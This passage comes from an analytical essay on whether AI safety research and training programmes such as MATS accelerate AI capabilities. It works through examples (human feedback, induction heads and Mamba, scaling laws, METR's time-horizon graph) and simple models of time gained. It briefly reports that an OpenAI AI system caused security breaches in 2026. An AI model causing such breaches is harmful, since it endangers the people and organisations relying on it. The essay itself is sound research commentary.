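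A comparison group would help show what difference the programmes make, but Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 had published one. They rely on asking participants instead. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have gone into alignment research anyway.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get people into safety careers faster. Someone who starts a safety job one year earlier because of MATS has added a year of safety work, so the fair comparison is between years of safety work and years of capabilities work. Kidd also thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, in which case one year would be a large part of the time left.

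Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Admission scores are noisy, so people just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, and any later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public. Another commenter had suggested randomising admissions, but Kidd objected because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own scholars. The near-miss comparison avoids this problem because it uses decisions that programmes have already made.

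The main outcome in the proposal is whether people work full-time on safety 18 months after the admission decision. Recording capabilities jobs as well would take little extra work, but a simple comparison would need around 430 people in each group to reliably detect that a programme had raised the share in capabilities from 5% to 10%. That is nearly everyone MATS has trained, and most of them were far from the admission cutoff. Several programmes would have to pool their records, as Thomas-Walters recommends, since most are too small to study alone.

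Even a good comparison of applicants would not show who else would have taken the job. Weronika Żurek, whom Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research fellowships in 2026. If a safety team can choose among several equally good candidates, training one more adds little to safety research. One more candidate also adds little to a capabilities team that already has many good applicants, so competition for jobs does not by itself show whether the programmes help safety or capabilities more.

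### Safety jobs inside AI companies

All these counts depend on what people call safety work. MATS said in a comment that alumni on safety teams at leading AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control, and some also ticked "capabilities". Clay likewise left those teams out of his 4.5%.

Some jobs could reasonably be called either safety or capabilities work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Kidd said that, judging by where money and people go, the field's main strategy is to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. An engineer who works on such a system has a safety job, but a system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably run other machine-learning experiments too, and the engineer's employer may want it for both.

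Habryka, who closed the Lightcone offices, has a rough test based on incentives rather than job titles. He asks whether a project mainly sends people to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A safety team at an AI company could fail this test even if everyone on it does useful safety research.

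Suppose that 20 of the 80 safety alumni have jobs that belong in the capabilities column. The ratio of safety to capabilities alumni falls from 8:1 to 2:1, and the break-even value of w rises to 0.5. Moving all 20 is a harsh assumption, because most jobs of this kind help safety to some extent. Splitting each job between the columns would be more accurate, but nobody has published the information needed to do that.

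### Later careers and founders

The alumni in the 2024 survey had finished the programme at most about two years earlier, so the survey doesn't cover later career moves. If 3% of those in safety moved to capabilities each year and nobody moved back, a group that started with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities would have about 59 in safety and 31 in capabilities after ten years. The 3% is invented, but people do make this move, as the three founders of Mechanize did. Some will also move from capabilities to safety. A capabilities researcher who has been through a safety programme may be quicker to change course if the evidence of danger grows.

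Each of these corrections has a fairly small effect alone, but the effects multiply. Moving the 20 company jobs, adding ten years of drift and crediting the programme with only a fifth of the remaining safety jobs leaves about 9 people added to safety and 46 to capabilities. The break-even value of w is then about 5, the bottom of MATS's range. This is close to a worst case, because it attributes every capabilities job to the programme but few of the safety jobs. Applying the one-fifth rule to both columns would lower the break-even value to about 1.

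Counting alumni also treats them all as equally important, which MATS does not believe. Rocket and colleagues defend its demanding admissions process by arguing that most of the programme's expected impact comes from the most promising applicants. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and one said in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without the programme. If impact is this concentrated, a few alumni could also do most of the harm.

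With w at 5, the benefit from the 80 safety alumni exceeds the harm from the 10 capabilities alumni by the equivalent of 390 capabilities researchers. One founder could cancel that surplus by starting a company that speeds up AI as much as 390 extra median researchers would. If a company had the effect of 10,000 researchers, a 4% chance that a group of this size produced its founder would cancel the expected benefit.

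Nobody can estimate that chance from the alumni records, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before MATS ran its first round, and its oldest alumni have had less than five years to found anything. Bergal's point that AI now has plenty of money and talent from elsewhere suggests that a new founder would add less than the founders of those labs did. But 10% of MATS alumni have founded safety start-ups, and a start-up can later move into capabilities work.

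## How does safety or fundamental research end up making AI more capable?

Safety researchers can contribute to capabilities without changing jobs, because anyone can use what they publish. Researchers can sometimes trace an idea from a safety paper into later systems through citations, shared authors and what the later researchers said they had borrowed. The best-documented example is training with human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

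### Human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This works well for a video game with a score, but it is very hard to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had programs learn the reward from people's choices instead. The group came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Amodei and Legg.

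A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give higher scores to the clips people choose. If it gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Predicted rewards of 2 and 1 for two clips, for example, give a probability of about 73% that a person will prefer the first. The researchers adjust the predictor to fit the human choices and train the program to raise its predicted reward. People then compare clips of the program's new behaviour.

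People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for programs to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks in the study, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues linked the work to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also wrote in their opening paragraph that handling goals nobody can specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Both benefits come from the system doing what people want, which makes it safer and more useful. The basic idea was not new. Christiano and colleagues cited work on learning from human ratings going back to 2011, and described their own contribution as scaling it up to deep learning and much harder tasks. This earlier work matters for judging whether others would soon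 have developed the method.

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers used the method to train language models to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to instructions of all kinds. They hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
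2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model practised giving answers that the reward model scored highly.

Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting models InstructGPT. They cite the 2017 paper as a source of the technique, and Christiano and Leike worked on both projects. OpenAI's Alignment team, a safety team, built InstructGPT.

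Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, so part of the gain came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on the first step, imitation, so training on rankings added a good deal.

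InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at doing what customers asked, but the direct check that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would probably have missed this. The check compares a method's effect on its safety target with its effect on general capability, and InstructGPT initially did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that the method made models safer and left capabilities about the same or slightly lower.

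OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection. The technical link is therefore well established, but it is much harder to say how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model, had a simple chat window and was free. The 85% figure measures preference for InstructGPT's answers, and there is no similar figure for how many of ChatGPT's users or investors came because of human feedback.

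### Induction heads and H3

Research on human feedback stayed largely within one company and a small group of people, while the best-known case from interpretability involves two groups with no authors in common.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), wanted to reverse-engineer the computations inside language models. They gave safety as their reason, since understanding why a model produces its outputs might help people fix current problems and anticipate later ones. They studied transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most other large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses components called attention heads to look back at earlier tokens and copy information from them.

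An induction head completes repeated patterns. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses these marks to find what followed "cat" last time and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

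Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

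Nine months later, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo used this work to design a competitor to the transformer. A transformer's attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the preceding text and updating it with each token, but they were worse than transformers at predicting language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to investigate why, and cited Olsson and colleagues for the idea that such tasks underlie in-context learning.

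In the induction task, a special marker appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on at least one of these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event or to compare tokens at different places in the text.

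They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens and another can store a token for the rest of the text. Multiplying their signals works like a gate. If "2" comes right after "a", the gate lets "2" into the long-term store, and when "a" appears again, a second gate releases the "2".

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
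|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which suggests that the two tasks identified a real weakness.

A hybrid with H3 in most layers and attention in two did better still, with a perplexity of 19.6. But a hybrid made from Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces alone had almost completely failed the induction task. Two layers of attention probably supplied the missing abilities, leaving little for H3's special design to add. The hybrid also generated text 2.4 times faster than a transformer, but this came from the general structure of state space models and had nothing to do with induction heads.

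Associative recall tasks predate the work of Olsson and colleagues. *Zoology* (2023) traces them to research from 1969 and to the Hopfield networks of 1982, and notes that researchers had tested several later recurrent networks on them. Olsson and colleagues contributed a reason to think that this old test mattered for large language models. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) gives them too much credit by saying they introduced the task, which it describes as a popular way to assess promising architectures that takes fairly few resources.

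The approach spread quickly. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) names interpretability as one inspiration for its test tasks, and *Zoology* uses the term "mechanistic design" for turning findings about how networks work into new architectures. The most influential successor was *Mamba* (2023), which uses an induction task as one of two running examples to show what earlier state space models could not do. Those models updated their summary of the input by the same rule for every token, so they could not retain or discard information based on its content. The Mamba architecture makes the update depend on the current token and simplifies the H3 design, which the paper calls the basis for the best-known architectures of this type.

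Mamba did reach commercial products. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, combines Mamba layers with attention, as do some of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Outsiders don't know whether the most capable models use anything from this line of research, because the leading companies keep their architectures secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) complains that this secrecy makes it impossible to know whether new interpretability techniques would work on those models. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether interpretability helped to design them. Critics of safety research sometimes cite H3 as a warning. It is good evidence that interpretability can guide the design of efficient models, but so far it is weak evidence that interpretability has shortened timelines.

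### Training models with interpretability

Newer work uses interpretability during training. Goodfire, a company backed by Anthropic, says its mission is to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". Its staff plan to use their safety findings to build better models themselves, rather than leave it to others to turn those findings into products.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Goodfire's methods. Reinforcement learning has been especially successful for code and maths, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Checking a long answer about history for false claims takes much longer, since a second model may have to search the web for each claim. But a model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the model states it confidently.

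The researchers therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to read this information. They began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label false claims. When a probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Other probes score how well it did this, and the scores become part of the reward for further training. Scoring with probes costs about a ninetieth as much as having Gemini judge each attempt.

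The full system cut false claims by 58% in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model.

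Prasad and colleagues present false claims as a test case for a wider class of tasks that are hard to check. If the method works for many of these tasks, it could extend reinforcement learning well beyond code and maths, much as human feedback extended it to goals that nobody could write down. So far they have shown that it works for only one behaviour in one fairly small model.

Goodfire has also explored using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach it calls intentional design. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used Ai2's open models to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual examples and test targeted fixes "without sacrificing broader capability gains". This is good for safety, but it also removes a reason to train more cautiously, because developers may no longer have to choose between a more capable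 model and a better-behaved one.

### Scaling laws

Measurement can speed up AI too, by telling people what to build or where to put their money. The scaling laws that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020 did both. When they divided a computing budget well between model size and training, a language model's prediction error L depended on the amount of computing power C roughly as

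L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times more computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11%. This relationship held over a very wide range, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying for it. A few months later OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei also co-wrote.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind revised the formula for dividing the budget. They found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat another of their models, which had 280 billion and had used about the same computing power. The original work had therefore also helped competitors by giving them a method to correct and improve.

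Scaling laws are useful in safety work because they can help people predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. But the people who discovered them used them to plan GPT-3, a deliberate advance in capabilities. Counting GPT-3 as a side effect of safety research would exaggerate how much accidental harm such research does. Safety research has also drawn on capabilities research, as when Olsson and colleagues took their measure of in-context learning from the scaling-law work.

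### Benchmarks and the METR graph

Safety researchers have also built widely used tests of general ability. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, who later helped propose the check for capabilities externalities, led the creation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For several years AI companies quoted MMLU scores when they launched models. A widely reported test gives developers a score to improve and helps them choose between ways of training a model.

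In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, she reports telling safety experts that she expected this to shorten the time until superhuman AI. The measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs faster. She thought the benefits outweighed this risk, because better measurements could convince people that advanced AI was close, if it was, and support rules that require stronger precautions as systems become more capable.

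Cotra asked 47 senior people in the field, whom she chose herself, whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said they initially felt torn. Nate Soares, who had no overall view, feared that tests would give false reassurance and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to bad results. Habryka leaned positive as long as the money did not pay for very large training runs. He was less sure about general interpretability research but guessed it was worthwhile.

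The best-known measurement of this kind came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's graph of time horizons rises exponentially, and people with very different aims have used it.

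*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a July 2026 piece by someone who had built one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's graph probably increases the risk from AI. Its main evidence is a January 2026 article by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. They wrote that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of AI agents on long tasks, and used METR's data to predict that agents would do a full day's expert work by 2028. The piece also compares the graph to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore called his law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invested enough to keep up with it.

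The article shows that investors noticed the graph, but not that they spent more because of it. The writer infers the extra spending from venture capitalists' tendency to follow one another, but by 2026 they had plenty of other reasons to invest in AI agents. A commenter pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have influenced any model released earlier. The commenter also argued that scaling laws are more like laws of physics than like Moore's law, because they do not depend on what anyone wants. That is true of how much a given amount of computing power improves a model, but people still decide how much computing power to buy, and a persuasive graph could affect that decision.

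Developers could also try to lengthen their models' time horizons directly. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could train on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally. The graph would then overstate progress, though the training could also produce some real progress if practice on long software tasks improves a model's work on others.

David Rein of METR told the interview podcast AXRP (episode 47, 2026) that METR's main worry is a different kind of acceleration, in which AI systems take over most AI research and make progress dangerously fast. METR measures AI systems' software and research skills to find out how close that is. Rein also said he sees the trend in these skills as something like an economic model, driven by companies competing to train better systems. If he is right, one graph can change the trend only by changing how much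 those companies and their investors spend. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told 80,000 Hours that the gap between what AI companies have internally and what outsiders can oversee should not become arbitrarily large.

Neither of those remarks addresses the charge about investors. Christiano came closer to addressing it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote in 2023 at the request of ARC Evals (now METR). He spoke only for himself but thought the team was broadly sympathetic to his view. He accepted that publishing test results could increase investment, but made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from speeding up AI.

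Like the commenter who defended GPT-3's early release, he expected a faster start to mean slower progress later. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. A day might also be worth twice as much later, when safety researchers can study more powerful systems, in which case the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. He would not have been surprised if the later slowdown were anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days, which would make the net effect anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8.

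Christiano also argued that test results mainly inform outsiders, such as governments, because the people building AI already have a good idea of what it can do. But investors are outsiders too, and they can respond much faster than governments. His argument gives too little weight to reactions like the Sequoia article. His conclusion could still be right if METR's results lead companies and governments to take many more precautions, but nobody has measured how much the results affect either precautions or investment.

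### Selling safer systems

Safety work can attract investment even if no researcher borrows an idea from it. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from its customers, who wanted help with tasks such as writing, brainstorming and summarising. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. For a business that summarises 1,000 documents, that means about 200 fewer summaries to correct. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, which matters to any company that offers a model to the public.

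Making ChatGPT safer and making it a better product were largely the same thing, so no one can say what share of the investment that followed was due to the safety improvements.

Interpretability now also has a large commercial value. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. The timing suggests that OpenAI at least partly wanted help with a safety problem. A company that can find the cause of such a failure can fix it and resume selling the system sooner, and it might use the same tools to train more capable models.

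Safety research does not always help sales. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can delay a release, and some safeguards make a system slower or more expensive. A method that fixes a problem is more likely to speed up adoption than a test that only finds one. But a test can also speed up adoption if it leads to a quick fix, or if a good result reassures customers.

### Comparing the cases

| Starting point | Later result | Time between them | Who came in between | What people could foresee |
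|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 5½ years | OpenAI researchers working on summaries and InstructGPT | Wider use of reinforcement learning, but not a chatbot boom |
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 months | Nobody; largely the same group | Nearly everything, since they planned it |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | Mamba, December 2023 | 21 months | The researchers behind H3 and related designs | Help for people designing alternatives to attention |
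| InstructGPT's safer answers, March 2022 | Investment after ChatGPT, from late 2022 | Under a year | Customers and investors | Higher sales |
| METR's graph, March 2025 | Sequoia's article, January 2026 | 10 months | Investors | More investment, which Cotra had predicted in 2023 |

A long delay did not make an effect harder to foresee. Human feedback took the longest to reach a major product, but Christiano and colleagues had described its general usefulness in their first paragraph. They could hardly have known that language models would matter most, since they tested the method only on games and simulated robots. The number of independent groups involved seems to matter more than the delay. The same people carried human feedback from one project to the next and said so in their papers, whereas several teams built on the work on induction heads, and its influence can't be traced inside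 companies that keep their designs secret.

In each case, an informed person could have predicted the likely route to more capable AI, but not by how many months the research would shorten AI timelines. Even now, nobody has a good estimate for any of them.

These cases also make prediction look easier than it was, because people remember them for having led somewhere. Suppose a reviewer in 2017 had marked 100 safety papers as likely to help capabilities, and five of them, including the work on human feedback, later did. The reviewer would have been wrong about the other 95. To find out whether such warnings are useful, someone would have to record them before the results are known and then count the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

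## How much of the acceleration would have happened anyway?

OpenAI's safety researchers developed a method that went straight into ChatGPT. If another company would have trained a similar chatbot with human feedback in the same year, the researchers made hardly any difference to when AI became more capable. Some people think this is true of most of what the safety field adds to capabilities, because others were about to do the same thing. Christiano has made the best-known case for this replacement argument, and he has a personal stake in it. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, and he later named making the method practical, and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, as one of two candidates for the work he was proudest of.

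### A small share of a large field

In Christiano's *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread from soon after he left OpenAI, someone asked him to suppose that his research had clearly proved harmful 100 years later and explain why. He listed five possible reasons in rough order of plausibility, with acceleration last. He said alignment techniques might hasten dangerous AI because developers need them to build systems with a big impact, or because the hope of benefiting from AI encourages more development. He thought it more plausible that he had crowded out better researchers or persuaded people of false claims.

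He believed that people who worry about such side effects often make "a huge quantitative error", because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. He accepted that perhaps half of all well-meant actions make the world worse in the end, for reasons nobody could predict. But he thought the harms that people do predict rarely matter much unless the project was pointless anyway. He made an exception for attempts to grab political power or undermine other people's plans, and he had some sympathy for much greater caution in biosecurity.

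Christiano argued that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be "a small part of that effort", but he was a much larger part of the work that would suffer if AI came too soon. This is Bostrom's 2015 argument about field sizes applied to a single career. Christiano acknowledged that his version assumes alignment work helps. If it doesn't, he said, he has more important reasons to stop doing it.

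A commenter replied that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they must be right about important things that the rest of the field has got surprisingly wrong. They might therefore contribute as much as a much larger group of other researchers in the field. The commenter also thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine-learning researchers.

Some of Christiano's guesses in the thread suggest how much one idea could matter. He put human-level AI about ten factors of ten away, across hardware and software, and expected about half of that to come from software. He thought the software half might be five to ten times as big as the gain from ReLU, a simple change to the function that artificial neurons compute. One idea as good as ReLU would therefore cover 5–10% of the whole distance, or one to two years of progress if the distance would take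 20 years at a steady pace. Christiano called the total "pretty made-up", and very few researchers ever have an idea that good. Comparing head counts works well for ordinary research, but the effect of a rare breakthrough depends much more on how soon somebody else would have found it.

### Would others have developed human feedback?

Christiano returned to the question in a 2023 post on the impact of human feedback, which *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes at length. He expected capabilities gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed things up. He also thought that each extra person adds less when many people work on something at once. He did not think human feedback mattered much commercially yet, since training models to imitate good answers worked "nearly as well". As the method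 became more valuable, it also became more certain that others would develop it. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could change these conclusions.

The evidence in this case is mixed. Imitation alone clearly did worse in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, though customers might still have paid for it. But the basic idea was older than the 2017 paper, and some of that paper's authors worked at DeepMind, so a second large company already knew the method. Chatbot developers would very likely have adopted it before long anyway.

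*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* questions whether other people pick up good ideas so quickly. It notes that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of it outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models. Once it became public, AI companies began training models to do it, which made the models considerably more capable.

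The example shows that a useful idea can go unnoticed for years, but it doesn't show how much faster AI would have advanced if everyone had known about it. The point about market pressure also applies mainly to the period before ChatGPT. AI companies now have far more money and many more people looking for such ideas, so others would probably find one sooner.

The essay also warns that if every alignment researcher relied on the replacement argument, their small accelerations would quickly add up. They would, but so would the benefits of their safety work, and multiplying both by the same number does not change which is larger. The warning is stronger when safety researchers excuse their own acceleration by saying that other safety researchers would have caused it anyway. If two safety groups have found the same training trick and each publishes because the other would have, the trick becomes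 public, even though it would have stayed private if both had held back. The excuse is much better when the replacement would be a competitor with no interest in safety.

### Does an early gain compound?

The same essay argues that even a small gain in capabilities can do great harm if it comes early. AI progress looks exponential for long stretches, so a small early gain leads to a much larger difference later. It illustrates this with a graph in which a small early increase makes the first lethal AI arrive much sooner.

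A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the increase in the graph represented between a third and a half of all the progress left before catastrophe. To have an effect that large, the commenter said, a researcher might need to find a way to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power.

The commenter also rejected the reasoning. If capabilities C grow exponentially,

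dC/dt = kC

then a researcher who suddenly raises C has only moved the field forward along the same curve. The time gained is however long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress, and it doesn't grow afterwards.

One of the essay's writers answered with an example: if a discovery brings in $2 billion of investment now, and that compounds at 20% a year, it will have added far more than $2 billion after ten years. That is correct, but the gain in time does not grow. If the field had $10 billion to begin with, the discovery raises this to $12 billion. After ten years the total is about $74 billion instead of $62 billion, so the gap has grown from $2 billion to $12 billion. Without the discovery, the field would have reached $12 billion after one year and $74 billion after eleven, so the discovery puts the field one year ahead throughout.

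Another commenter agreed that the argument fails for an exponential but suggested it might work for a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate itself rises. It fails there too, because whenever the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, a jump forward saves exactly the time others would have needed to cover the same ground. To save more time than that, an early advance would have to change something else, such as how much investors spend. Anyone worried about compounding therefore has more reason to look at effects on spending and competition than at the shape of the curve.

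Christiano thought that an early advance slows progress later. In his view, avoiding human feedback would create an overhang, a store of unused potential that people would later exploit all at once. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also disputes this, on the grounds that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities.

In the ideal case for Christiano's side, as one commenter described it, pressing a button instantly completes half of the research left before AGI, and research then halts for long enough that AGI arrives on the same date as before. Safety researchers would gain years with more advanced systems. In the opposite case, an overhang is the only thing holding back AGI, and using it up brings AGI immediately. Real advances fall between the two, and they are further from the ideal case if an impressive result persuades people to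 spend more.

### Scaling on purpose

Christiano thinks safety-minded people have sped up AI, but almost entirely by deliberately training larger models. He thinks safety and capabilities researchers both have plenty of interesting ideas that are mostly irrelevant to progress. He considers the field's preference for clever ideas over spending money on bigger networks one of its most surprising and persistent mistakes. OpenAI corrected that mistake sooner than others might have, mainly by training GPT-3, and some of the people responsible cared about safety. But they expected GPT-3 to be a big advance in capabilities, so it was not an accidental by-product of safety research.

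This fits his 2021 claim that big changes take deliberate effort. It also supports the commenter who disagreed with him, because a small group had an outsized influence by seeing something that most of the field had missed. If other companies held back from scaling for institutional reasons, as Google did for a time, they would also have been slow to do what OpenAI did if OpenAI hadn't done it.

The distinction between by-products and deliberate scaling should reassure someone deciding whether to publish a paper on interpretability. It is less reassuring for someone who runs or funds a training programme, because a graduate's deliberate decision to train the largest model in the world is still an indirect effect of the programme.

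### Has the effect shrunk?

In July 2026, commenters on the LessWrong page of Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI timelines, argued over whether such outsized influence is still possible. One repeated the argument from shares and said the past was an exception. When Yudkowsky wrote about AGI in 2008, hardly anyone took it seriously, so he supplied a large part of the discussion, and he had an unusually big audience of people with the talent to build AI. Now, the commenter argued, the idea is "in the water supply" at the leading companies, so one more person who comes to AI through the safety movement should make much less difference.

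The reply was that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the past decade's AI progress, and both have close ties to safety researchers. Anyone who leaves out their founding will badly underestimate how much safety work contributes to capabilities.

The first commenter thought the two views were compatible. In the commenter's view, the safety movement did only a small part of all capabilities work, but a much larger part of the work by people who believed in AGI. Those people started the companies to build it. The commenter thought the movement lost this outsized role once belief in AGI became common. In Christiano's 2021 thread, Beth Barnes of METR had predicted that safety researchers would cause a good deal of acceleration, and the commenter thought her prediction had held up. The commenter expected new recruits to cause much less acceleration from now on, but admitted that this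 was not clear-cut.

The person arguing the other side objected to treating everyone who believes in AGI alike. Some people try to work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like, while others talk about AGI because it has become respectable. They argued that the first group still drives a lot of acceleration, by working out what should come next and then often building it. They gave the example of Anthropic, whose staff took superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) more seriously than most researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI. They thought this helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. They also thought Barnes was now making a similar mistake by underestimating how much METR speeds up AI.

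Anthropic's success is weak evidence for this, because its founders had also built GPT-3 and raised a lot of money. Also, by the end of November 2026, Amodei could write that recursive self-improvement had "quickly gained attention in AI policy", so the idea no longer gives a small group much of an advantage. To have the same influence, independent thinkers would need another important idea that the large companies are ignoring. A few may well have one, but most people who take an introductory course will not, and for them the first commenter is probably right.

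### A simple model

A rough formula makes it easier to see what these disagreements amount to in time:

time gained = share of effort added × elasticity × duration × (1 − replacement)

The share is the extra research effort as a fraction of the field's existing effort. Elasticity is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1%. Multiplying the two gives the increase in speed, and multiplying that by the duration gives the extra progress, measured as the time the field would otherwise have needed to make it. The last factor removes what others would have done anyway. The formula works best when the share is small.

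Suppose 50 people join 10,000 capabilities researchers for four years, the elasticity is 0.5, and nobody would have taken their place. They add 0.5% to the effort and 0.25% to the speed, which brings AI forward by less than four days. Now suppose a new company adds 10% to the field's effort for five years, and half of this would have happened without it. That brings AI forward by about 46 days.

| Invented case (elasticity 0.5 throughout) | Share added | Duration | Replacement | Time gained |
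|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty typical researchers | 0.5% | 4 years | 0% | 3.7 days |
| Fifty researchers who each do the work of 20 | 10% | 4 years | 0% | 73 days |
| A new company, half replaced | 10% | 5 years | 50% | 46 days |
| A new company whose rivals respond by adding twice as much effort as it did | 10% | 5 years | −200% | 9 months |

The first two rows give some idea of the possible effect of a training programme, because both use fifty people, slightly more than the number of MATS alumni who seem to work on capabilities. The rows differ only in how much each person counts for, which was the subject of the 2021 exchange.

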